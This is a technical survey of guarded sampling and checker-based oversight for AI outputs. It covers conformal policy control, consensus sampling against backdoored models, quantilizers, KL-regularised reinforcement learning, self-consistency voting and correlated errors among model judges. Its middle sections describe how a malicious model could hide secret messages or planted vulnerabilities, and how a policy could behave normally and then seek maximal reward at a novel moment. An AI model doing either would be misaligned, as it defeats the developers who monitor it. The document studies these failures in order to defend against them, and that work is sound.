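A language model can rarely predict the consequences of its text as well as SOOPER's networks predict the path of a car. Its developer can, however, compute how likely each configuration is to produce a given output. Suppose the coding agent that has to "clean up old branches" has only three possible responses, and that only deleting from the shared server is unsafe. The probabilities here are invented:

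| Response | Exploratory mode | Conservative mode | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask which branches to delete | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| Delete on the user's machine | 0.3 | 0.299 | 1.003 |
| Delete from the server (unsafe) | 0.2 | 0.001 | 200 |

The ratio for the unsafe response is far higher than the others. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit such ratios. They begin with a reference policy π₀ whose average loss is within the user's risk tolerance α, and an optimised policy π that may have been through any kind of training. They then cap π at β times the reference policy and rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to 1:

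π^(β)(output) ∝ min(π(output), β × π₀(output))

In the example, any β below 0.71 reproduces the conservative mode. The agent deletes from the server 0.125% of the time at β = 1, about 1.2% at β = 10, and about 11% at β = 100. At β = 200 and above, the cap has no effect, and the agent deletes from the server 20% of the time.

The difficulty is choosing β. A developer could estimate the risk at each value and take the boldest one that looks safe, but this favours values whose risk the data happen to understate. Prinster and colleagues avoid that bias as follows:

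1. Run the reference policy and record which of its outputs caused a loss.
2. For a candidate β, weight each record by how much more often the capped policy would produce that output than the reference policy does.
3. Add an imaginary record with the largest possible loss and the largest possible weight, to stand for the next, unknown output.
4. Start with the smallest β and raise it, stopping just before the weighted average loss first exceeds α.
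5. In use, draw from the optimised policy and accept the output with probability min(1, βπ₀/π), or draw again. (For small β, it is more efficient to draw from the reference policy.)

Suppose the developer of the coding agent has 500 records and tolerates a 2% risk. The conservative mode deletes from the server once in a thousand responses, so the records probably contain no deletions. If they contain none, and the safe responses appear in their expected proportions, the search stops at a β of about 8. The true risk there is 1%, half of what the developer allowed. The limit on β in this case comes mostly from the imaginary record, which prevents the developer from treating a harm absent from the data as impossible. A single recorded deletion would lower β to about 4 and the risk to 0.5%.

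The theorem puts the expected loss of the deployed policy at no more than

α + *BKε*

where *B* is the largest possible loss, *K* measures how sharply the weights change with β, and *ε* measures how far the chosen β tends to move when one record is replaced by another. Unlike many safety theorems, this one needs no smoothness in the way the world responds. *K* depends on the two policies, which the developer can inspect.

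The guarantee is an average over requests, so it allows a high risk on a rare kind of request if the risk elsewhere is low. It also assumes that future requests resemble those in the records and that the weights are exact. Exact weights require too much computation after several rounds of deployment, so Prinster and colleagues approximate the earlier policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples. Their experiments therefore don't test the exact method that the theorem covers.

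One of the three experiments used a related procedure to set a confidence threshold for medical claims in GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers. Over 25 random data splits, the share of kept claims that were false stayed at or below every target, and the procedure kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives. In a second experiment, a learner chose which examples to add to its training set from three datasets, on robot arms, aerofoils and healthcare use. The cap held infeasible choices to the 20% target while prediction error fell.

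The remaining experiment comes closest to testing an exploratory language model. A model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without the cap, the share of infeasible proposals rose to nearly 80%. The cap limited that share, and with a tolerance above 60% the search did slightly better than without the cap, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations. A failure rate of 60% is tolerable when each failure uses up one evaluation, but these results provide little evidence about harms that must stay below one in 10,000.

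Such low rates also require a lot of data. The imaginary record carries at least as much weight as the average real one, so with *n* records the estimated risk can't fall below *B*/(*n*+1). If the largest loss, *B*, is 1, a tolerance of one in 10,000 requires about 10,000 records from the conservative mode before β can rise at all.

### Releasing only what both distributions support

Losses can be recorded only if someone can recognise them. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) consider harms that may be impossible to detect in the output, such as a secret message hidden in ordinary text or a vulnerability planted in working code. They reason that if a trustworthy model would have produced the same output with nearly the same probability, releasing it adds little risk, even if a malicious model wrote it.

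Their algorithm takes *k* distributions, a number *s* of them that the developer assumes to be safe, without knowing which, and a maximum number of rounds *R*. In each round it picks one distribution at random, draws an output *y*, and releases it with probability

(average of the *s* smallest probabilities given to *y*) / (average of all *k* probabilities given to *y*)

If it doesn't release *y*, it starts another round. After *R* rounds without a release, it abstains.

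With two distributions and *s* = 1, the acceptance probability is the smaller probability divided by the average of the two. For the coding agent this gives:

| Response | Chance of drawing it | Chance of accepting it | Chance of releasing it in one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.6 | 83% | 0.5 |
| Delete on the user's machine | 0.2995 | 99.8% | 0.299 |
| Delete from the server (unsafe) | 0.1005 | 1% | 0.001 |

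The last column is the smaller of the two modes' probabilities. Its total, 0.8, is the chance that a round releases a response. With three rounds, the system abstains on 0.8% of requests and deletes from the server on 0.12%, compared with 20% for the exploratory mode alone. The released responses have the same proportions as under Prinster and colleagues' cap with β = 1, but that cap requires a developer to know which policy is the safe one, whereas consensus sampling would give the same result if the two were swapped.

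Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest distributions. In each round, the chance of releasing a given output is the average of its *s* smallest probabilities across the distributions, which can't exceed its average probability under the *s* safest ones. Over *R* rounds, that chance can grow at most *R*-fold. In the example, the bound is 3 × 0.1%, or 0.3%. The bound holds for every prompt and for any set of outputs that someone might later decide is unsafe, so the developer needn't define harm in advance.

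Suppose the conservative mode shares the exploratory mode's misreading of "clean up" and also gives the server deletion a probability of 0.2, with 0.56 for asking and 0.24 for deleting locally. The smaller of the two modes' probabilities is now 0.5 for asking, 0.24 for deleting locally and 0.2 for the server deletion. The algorithm accepts the server deletion whenever either mode proposes it. Because the algorithm rejects only where the modes disagree, and they disagree only about the safe responses, the server deletion makes up 21% of what the system releases, slightly more than the 20% in either mode alone. The theorem still holds, but for three rounds it guarantees only that the risk is below 60%. The system's behaviour would not alert the developer, since it abstains on only about one request in 5,000.

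This limits which attacks consensus sampling can stop. Kalai and colleagues expect it to do better against *backdoors*, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model, than against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safety training. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than *k* − *s* of the models, whereas some jailbreaks already work on many models. If the *k* distributions are configurations of one model, a backdoor in its weights is probably in all of them.

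### What it costs to abstain

The safety of consensus sampling depends on abstaining. Suppose an attacker has made the exploratory mode delete from the server every time, while the conservative mode keeps its original probabilities. Deleting from the server is then the only response that both modes can produce, and the conservative mode gives it a probability of 0.001. With three rounds, the system causes harm on 0.3% of requests and abstains on the other 99.7%. The bound holds, but every response the system releases is harmful. Retrying after each abstention effectively raises *R*, and after a thousand rounds the chance of a deletion would be 63%.

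The chance of abstaining after *R* rounds is (1−*Z*)^*R*, where *Z* is the chance that a round releases something. For cases with a safe majority, Kalai and colleagues relate *Z* to the *overlap* of the safe distributions, which is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe distribution gives the output. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^*R*. Getting this below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also raises the risk bound to 44 times the safe models' average. Two configurations have no safe majority if one may be bad, so this limit on abstention doesn't apply to them.

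*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises consensus sampling for abstaining too often. In simulations built from the output distributions of three Qwen models, with artificially perturbed distributions serving as the unsafe models, it abstained 72% of the time when safe models were in the majority and 83% when the unsafe ones colluded. The paper proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which keeps a list of rejected outputs and returns a well-supported output from that list if no round releases anything, so it never abstains. Its average "safe rate" was 77%, compared with 13% for consensus sampling.

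Those figures make the repair look better than it is. The safe rate is the share of all requests for which a safe model wrote the answer, so every abstention counts as a failure. When most of the models were safe, the safe ones wrote about 72% of the answers that consensus sampling gave and 83% of those the repaired version gave, which is a much smaller improvement. The proof of the repaired method's risk bound also treats the final step, where the method picks from the rejected outputs, as too rare to matter. But the method reaches that step whenever the original would have abstained, which in these simulations was most of the time.

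No repair can remove this trade-off entirely. Kalai and colleagues prove that a method that always answers can't guarantee a risk below 1/*Z* times that of the safe distributions, whichever those turn out to be. For the sabotaged agent, 1/*Z* is 1,000. With three rounds, Reliable Consensus Sampling would make that agent delete from the server about 88% of the time, because the deletion is the only candidate that both modes support. (The case falls outside its guarantee, which requires a safe majority.)

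A developer with a conservative mode has a simpler option, because they know which mode is meant to be safe. When consensus sampling abstains, the system can release a fresh draw from the conservative mode, so the user always gets a response. The risk is then at most *R* + 1 times the conservative mode's own. For the unsabotaged agent with one round, it comes to 0.12%. The system can instead ask a human, which is practical if it abstains on 1% of requests but hardly practical at 72%.

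### When the trusted distribution is an imitation

The idea of staying close to trusted behaviour is older than these algorithms. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced *quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed as an alternative to agents that maximise a goal. An agent told only to make money on the stock market might crash the market in the process, because its goal doesn't penalise that. A quantilizer instead ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by how well they serve the goal, then chooses at random from the top fraction *q*.

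Suppose the conservative mode is the trusted distribution, and a faulty goal ranks deleting from the server highest, followed by deleting locally and then asking. A maximiser would always delete from the server. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 samples from the top tenth of the conservative mode's probability, as ranked by the goal. That tenth consists of all the server deletions (0.001) and some of the local ones (0.099), so the quantilizer deletes from the server 1% of the time. However wrong the goal is, a quantilizer can never make an action more than 1/*q* times as likely as the trusted distribution does, which is again a cap on ratios, with β = 1/*q*. But if the agent quantilizes each step separately, the factors multiply, and a harm that takes three particular steps in a row could become 1,000 times as likely.

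Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually rely on something looser, a penalty for diverging from a reference model. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(*y*) log [π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)]

which is the average, over the new policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio that a quantilizer caps. Because it limits an average, the policy can raise one ratio a great deal if it keeps the others low. The coding agent's exploratory mode is about 1.3 bits from its conservative mode, and a policy that always deleted from the server would be about 10 bits away. An agent with an allowance of 10 bits for its whole lifetime could therefore behave normally until a decisive moment and then take a one-in-a-thousand action with certainty.

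Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this becomes worse when the reference has only learned to imitate trusted people. In a new situation, a good imitator has to be uncertain about what those people would do. It therefore gives some probability to actions they would never take, and reinforcement learning can amplify that probability. Staying close to the imitator also doesn't imply staying close to the people. If they never take an action and the imitator takes it one time in a hundred, a policy identical to the imitator has infinite divergence from the people, even though its divergence from the imitator is zero.

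Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts that people will pursue the highest reward. Describing the switch takes only a little extra code, so the imitator gives this second hypothesis a reasonable prior probability. Data from before the event can't count against it, because both hypotheses predict the same behaviour until then. A policy that waits for the event and then seeks nearly maximal reward therefore has only a small KL divergence from the imitator, however well the people behaved.

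More training data hardly helps, because even a very large dataset leaves some simple events that have never happened. The safe allowance depends on the complexity of the simplest such event, and Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data accumulates, this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists within the allowance, but not that training would find it, and real language models only roughly resemble the idealised imitator. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with Mixtral-8x7B as the reference and found that it exploited the reference model's tendency to keep assigning some probability to simple behaviour. They call the result bad but not catastrophic, and consider current systems too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. The experiment supports the claim that an imitator's uncertainty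 can be exploited, but leaves open whether policies that gain nearly maximal reward are simple enough in practice for the full theorem to apply.

One proposed imitator asks for help when it is uncertain, instead of spreading probability over actions it can't rule out. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, 2020) describes a related agent that plans for the worst of many possible worlds and may hand control to a mentor, either a human or a known-safe policy. In the limit, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. Both designs are theoretical ideals that could only be built in approximate form. Like them, a conservative mode would have to treat its own unfamiliarity with a situation as a reason to hold back.

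### Whether two modes of one model meet the assumptions

The conservative mode has to be safe when it *acts*. Most measurements of checkers don't show whether it is, because they record how often a model approves someone else's bad proposals, not how often it would make bad proposals itself under cautious instructions. Prinster and colleagues' method requires the second kind of record, which a developer could collect by running the conservative mode on real tasks in a protected environment and counting the harms. This would measure ordinary mistakes fairly well, but it would be less informative about situations that have never come up, where Cohen and colleagues expect a learned reference to fail.

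How the developer makes the mode conservative also matters. Lowering the temperature is a poor method because it favours whichever response is already most likely. If the temperature applies to whole responses, halving it squares their probabilities and rescales them, so the chance of deleting from the server falls from 20% in the exploratory mode to about 11% in the conservative mode. But if the exploratory mode had given the deletion a 50% chance, and the safe responses 20% and 30%, halving the temperature would raise the chance of deletion to 66%. Cautious instructions can lower the probability much further, but only if the model identifies the deletion as the kind of action they cover.

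Of the method's conditions, overlap seems the easiest for configurations of one model to meet. Kalai and colleagues name different system instructions for the same model as one way to get variety without losing overlap. Long outputs are still a problem, because harmless differences in wording add up. Suppose a reply contains 100 independent choices between "delete" and "remove", and the exploratory mode picks "delete" 60% of the time and the conservative mode 40%. Their overlap is 80% for one choice but only about 4% for the whole reply, so consensus sampling with ten rounds would abstain 64% of the time because of word choice alone. Overlap in real text is somewhat higher, because a model that has written "delete" once tends to keep using it. Reasoning before answering adds another difficulty. If the reasoning counts as part of the output, the overlap shrinks; otherwise, the probability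 of an answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it.

Guarded sampling probably suits short, structured choices, such as which command to run, better than essays or large pieces of code. Kalai and colleagues also suggest having a small trusted model write the output with hints from larger models, or making acceptance 2^*L* times as likely, which raises the risk bound by the same factor.

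However, the shared weights that make the two modes overlap on good outputs also make them overlap on bad ones. The method needs the modes to agree about nearly everything safe and disagree about what is harmful, and a developer can't tell from high overlap whether they disagree about harm. The method also can't distinguish dangerous novelty from valuable novelty. If the exploratory mode finds an excellent solution that the conservative mode would almost never have written, the ratio is high and the system will probably reject it. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one, but such solutions are the reason many developers want an exploratory mode.

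Risk also accumulates across requests, so a low bound for each one can still allow a high total. At 0.12% per request, the agent in the original example has about a 71% chance of deleting from the server at least once in 1,000 independent requests of this kind. The conservative mode alone, at 0.1%, would have a 63% chance, so a reference that is safe enough for one use may not be safe enough for an agent that works all day. Leaks of secret information add up in the same way. Kalai and colleagues show that a malicious model can leak at most log₂(*R*+1) bits per answer, or 2 bits with three rounds, but over 1,000 answers that allows up to 250 characters of ordinary text.

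SOOPER handles accumulation better because it keeps a running total of safety penalties and falls back to its cautious policy before the total reaches a set limit. A coding agent could do something similar across a whole session, with larger penalties for actions that are hard to undo. But it would have to learn the penalty for each action soon after taking it. A robot's sensors can immediately detect that it has hit a tire, but a planted vulnerability adds nothing to the total until somebody finds it.

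## Agreement among repeated samples and among different models

Guarded sampling requires knowing the probability that each configuration assigns to an output. Developers who rent a model from another company often can't see these probabilities, but they can still sample several answers and count how many agree. The conservative mode is then only a rule to release an answer if enough samples support it and otherwise abstain. The rule catches an error only if other samples, or other models, answer differently.

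### Voting on the final answer

Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). Until then, a model that reasoned step by step usually wrote one solution, taking the most probable word each time. Self-consistency has three steps:

1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.
2. Sample several solutions at a temperature above zero, so that they take different paths.
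3. Discard the reasoning and return the most common final answer.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that voting over 40 samples raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A vote can succeed even when most samples are wrong. If 30% of samples are right and no single wrong answer gets more than 10%, the right answer wins. But if 40% instead share one wrong answer, that answer wins, and drawing more samples makes this more certain.

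Voting can therefore raise average accuracy slightly while lowering accuracy on many individual problems. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 graduate-level science problems. Voting raised their average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, but lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% and 65.7% of the problems, respectively. The averages rose because a few large gains outweighed the many losses, the largest of which was 47 percentage points. Before voting, the model was getting that problem right at least 47% of the time, so its samples disagreed, and a program that required 80% agreement would have abstained.

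Stronger models often give the same answer in every sample, so voting changes nothing. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law school admission test, GPT-5 scored 97.4% on 77 questions both with one sample and with a vote of five. The few errors that leading models made were the same in all five samples. But on a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's answers and made no correct answer wrong.

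Reasoning before answering makes a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, using the same weights in both modes. Each model answered every problem in five benchmarks eight times. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. But reasoning also made errors less common. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%, and voting closed about a quarter of the remaining gap to full accuracy in either mode. A checker that reasons will therefore be wrong less often, but when it is wrong, its samples are less likely to reveal the error by disagreeing.

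Agreement is a weak guide to correctness on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), the rank correlation between how strongly samples agreed and whether their majority was right never exceeded 0.6. gpt-4.1's samples agreed most on the graduate-level science questions, where their agreement was least correlated with correctness, at 0.20. Althoubi cites Ding's finding that when more than 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed on such a question, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. That figure is rough because the students who collected the samples didn't log the exact version of the model. Althoubi also tried seven methods of weighting the votes by confidence, on eight models and five benchmarks, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote.

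A developer can estimate beforehand whether a vote would improve accuracy enough to justify the extra samples. For yes-or-no decisions, *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that two samples per question, on a test set with known answers, are enough to bound the accuracy of a vote of any size. The share of questions on which both samples are right gives the average squared chance of success, the counterpart of the average in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. The result is a range because different patterns of difficulty can produce the same pairs of answers. In the earlier example, each of the two models with 60% accuracy would give two right answers on 45% of questions, although a very large vote would raise one model's accuracy and lower the other's.

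### Grouping answers by meaning

A vote needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or option letters. Sentences are harder, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by sampling about ten answers and having a language model test which ones imply each other. Answers that imply each other go into one group. If *p*_i is the share of the probability in group *i*, the *semantic entropy* is

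−Σ *p*_i log *p*_i

With ten equally weighted answers, semantic entropy is 0 if they all mean the same, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.3 if every answer means something different. When Farquhar and colleagues repeatedly asked a model the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. A system can warn the user or abstain when semantic entropy is high.

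The evaluation used *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless detector scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for a method that asked the model whether its answer was true. To check a longer text, a model splits it into separate claims and writes questions that each claim would answer. The original model answers those questions several times, and the system computes the entropy of the answers.

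Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for errors that are arbitrary, which they call confabulations, and say that it doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. (The vocabulary is unsettled: *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for an error that recurs however one phrases the question, which is nearly the opposite.)

Another problem with long answers is that an invented claim becomes part of the text from which the model continues. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) compared the first unsupported claim in a run with those that immediately followed it, using answers from four small Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, which outnumbered the first ones almost four to one. A reader who sees a warning on one sentence should probably also distrust the next few, even if they carry none.

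### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that sampling can't reveal. They took the answer a model gives when it always chooses the most probable word, then drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They called a wrong first answer a *self-consistent error* if all 15 samples meant the same thing as it did, and an *inconsistent error* if any sample differed in meaning.

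They counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, using science questions from SciQ and general knowledge questions from TriviaQA. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Resampling therefore can't catch as large a share of the errors in larger models.

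Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of detector on four models. Each test set paired correct answers with only one kind of error, and both sets had equal numbers of wrong answers. A *probe* is a small neural network that learns from labelled examples to recognise errors in a model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while reading text. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.1-8B on SciQ, including a version of the probe that draws on a second model:

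| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether the answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model's own hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| That probe combined with one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition. These errors have no spread between samples, while some right answers do, so the detector tends to rate the right answers as more likely to be wrong. The drop in the other rows is more informative, because those methods don't compare samples. Errors that a model always repeats also seem to look more like correct answers inside the model.

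For the last row, the second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe on its hidden states scores the answer. A weighted average then combines this probe with the first model's own. This raised the score for self-consistent errors in all 16 comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.10. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from the same family helped nearly as much as one from a different family. A probe on Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.869 by itself and one on Llama 3.1-70B scored 0.874, while the smaller model's own probe scored 0.825. Combining the smaller model's own probe with one on a Llama model scored about 0.01 higher than combining it with one on a Qwen model, at both sizes tested (3 billion and about 70 billion parameters). The method needs labelled examples and access to the second model's hidden states, so it is easiest to use with open models.

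### When two models choose the same wrong answer

Tan and colleagues tried a second model because different models seldom shared self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen always repeated one error. Kim and colleagues found that two models on one leaderboard chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, but they counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues also counted questions that the second model got right. A developer choosing a checker needs to know what share of all the first model's errors the checker would repeat. For example, if the checker is wrong on 30% of those errors and picks the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it repeats 18% of the first model's errors.

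Kim and colleagues studied over 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 14,042 four-option questions, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Agreement on the second leaderboard was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and about 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. Larger and more accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

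Two models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than chance predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose the models that miss a question choose its three wrong options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Two models choosing independently at those rates would agree on 54% of the questions they both missed. Some of the 60% agreement may therefore come from tempting wrong options rather than similar training. The cause hardly matters to a developer who wants a checker, since a checker that picks the same wrong option lets the error through.

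*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures similarity with *CAPA*, or chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, which corrects for the models' accuracy:

CAPA = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

The observed agreement, *c*_obs, is the chance that the two models pick the same option when each draws from its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. The expected agreement, *c*_exp, is the agreement between two independent models of the same accuracy that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more than their accuracy explains, and a CAPA of one means they behave identically. If two models agree on 90% of four-option questions and each is 90% accurate, *c*_exp is 0.813 and CAPA is 0.46. With the same agreement but only 50% accuracy, *c*_exp is 0.333 and CAPA is 0.85. CAPA counts different wrong answers as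 disagreement, a distinction that simpler measures of shared error ignore, but a tempting wrong option still raises the score.

The same work used CAPA to test nine models as judges. Each judge marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after correcting for the judged model's accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used one model's answers as the answer key. This overrated models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, because shared errors counted as correct.

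CAPA also rose with accuracy across 130 models, even between models from different developers. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. The study relies on multiple-choice questions and cannot establish what causes the similarity, though harder questions explained little of it.

### What newer models share

Most of those models are now old, but newer ones do not seem to err more independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula for effective votes, three such judges count as 1.4 independent ones. In a wider set of six leading models, the error correlation was 0.42 for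 pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models, so combining models from different companies did not visibly reduce it. Correlations between a leading model and a small open one averaged only 0.07.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often every model is wrong on the same problem, which pairwise correlations can't determine. All 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote or selection among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.1% of the problems.

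Chen's comparison of question formats matters for most of the studies here. When 79 graduate-level science questions came with answer options, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options and had the models write their own answers, all of them missed the same ten questions. With dozens of models choosing among four options, at least one will usually guess right, so multiple-choice tests can hide blind spots that all the models share.

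How much models' errors overlap also depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, with 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Some of this correlation must come from the events, since an unlikely outcome makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. The study cites other work that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks and found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. Madhyastha (2025), in *Task-Aware Evaluation and Error-Overlap Analysis for Large Language Models*, compared 17 models on questions, instructions and mathematics, and likewise found that overlap varied a good deal with the pair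 and the task. A low correlation on one task is therefore poor evidence that a pair of models will suit another task.

### Making a checker err differently

Rewording the question is the easiest change to make. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* distinguishes errors that disappear when the question is rephrased from errors that survive any phrasing, so asking in several ways can expose only the first kind. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, judges with different prompts shared as many errors as judges with the same prompt, even though some prompts had judges pick the better response directly and others had them rate both responses first.

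Light retraining also did little to reduce shared errors. Two judges trained from the same model with different random seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, above the average of 0.24 between different models. Fine-tuning three small models to judge better lowered the average correlation only from 0.174 to 0.153.

Changing the form of the work has shown clearer effects. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming tasks into precise specifications, either twice in the same formal language or once in each of two languages. When both versions were wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time in one language and 21.9% across two. On a second set of tasks, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. A model that misunderstands the task will probably make the same mistake in both versions, which may be why the improvement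 was not larger.

Running code adds evidence from outside the model. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took a majority vote over 16 samples on 150 competition mathematics questions, using three open models. They then had the same model either reason eight more times or write eight programs, and replaced the original answer if enough of the new results agreed on another one. With a threshold of six out of eight, the programs corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong. Further reasoning corrected very few at any threshold, and none when seven or eight had to agree. A program does its arithmetic correctly and can search thousands of cases, although the model still has to set up the problem properly. Ma and Zhang did not test which of these advantages mattered.

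A developer can also look for a second model whose text shares few patterns with the first's. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected open-ended text from 38 models and measured how much one model's text helped a program compress another's. They corrected for how often each character appears, so that the measure reflected shared patterns in the order of the text. They then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs with the least in common shared about half as many excess errors as pairs with the most (0.086 against 0.167 on a scale like CAPA's). Differences in the meaning of the text predicted almost nothing. The relation is weak for any one pair, with a partial rank correlation of −0.22, so a developer can use the measure to shortlist checkers but would still need to test them.

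### More samples or another model

Samples from one model share more errors than samples from different models. In Chen's test, nine samples of the best model had an error correlation of 0.80, while six different models of similar accuracy had a correlation of 0.42. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured correlations of 0.906 within a model and 0.591 between models on questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. At those values, thirty samples from one model are equivalent to 1.1 independent samples, and thirty from different models are equivalent to 1.65.

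Voting across different models still helps only a little, even under good conditions. In Chen's tests, three votes from different models of similar accuracy beat three votes from the best model alone by 2.7 points on average. When Chen formed trios without matching their accuracy, the vote scored an average of 10 points below the best member on hard questions, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models also scored below the best member, at 84.3% against 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select the right answer. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote of twelve models on medical questions matched the best single model at about ten times the cost.

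Weighting the models can help. *Best-of-∞* (2025) chose weights for three-model mixtures using one year's mathematics contest and tested them on the next year's. The mixture matched or beat its strongest member in 106 of 165 cases. Ma and Zhang used a stronger model to correct a weaker one's vote. This did better than the weaker model alone, but they could not show that it beat eight samples from the stronger model. A developer who can use the stronger model for checking should therefore first consider using it to answer.

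These results concern which answer to return. A conservative mode can also return nothing, which changes the comparison. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. On 60 of those 100 questions, a new sample repeats the error half the time. On the other 40, every sample repeats it. If the system draws five new samples and abstains when any of them disagrees, it still releases about 2 of the 60 errors and all of the 40. If it instead compares each answer with one sample from another model, and that model repeats a quarter of all the errors, it releases 25. The second model doesn't need to be more accurate than the first, but a weak one causes many false alarms. If it is wrong on 15% of the 900 questions that the first model got right, the system withholds 135 correct answers.

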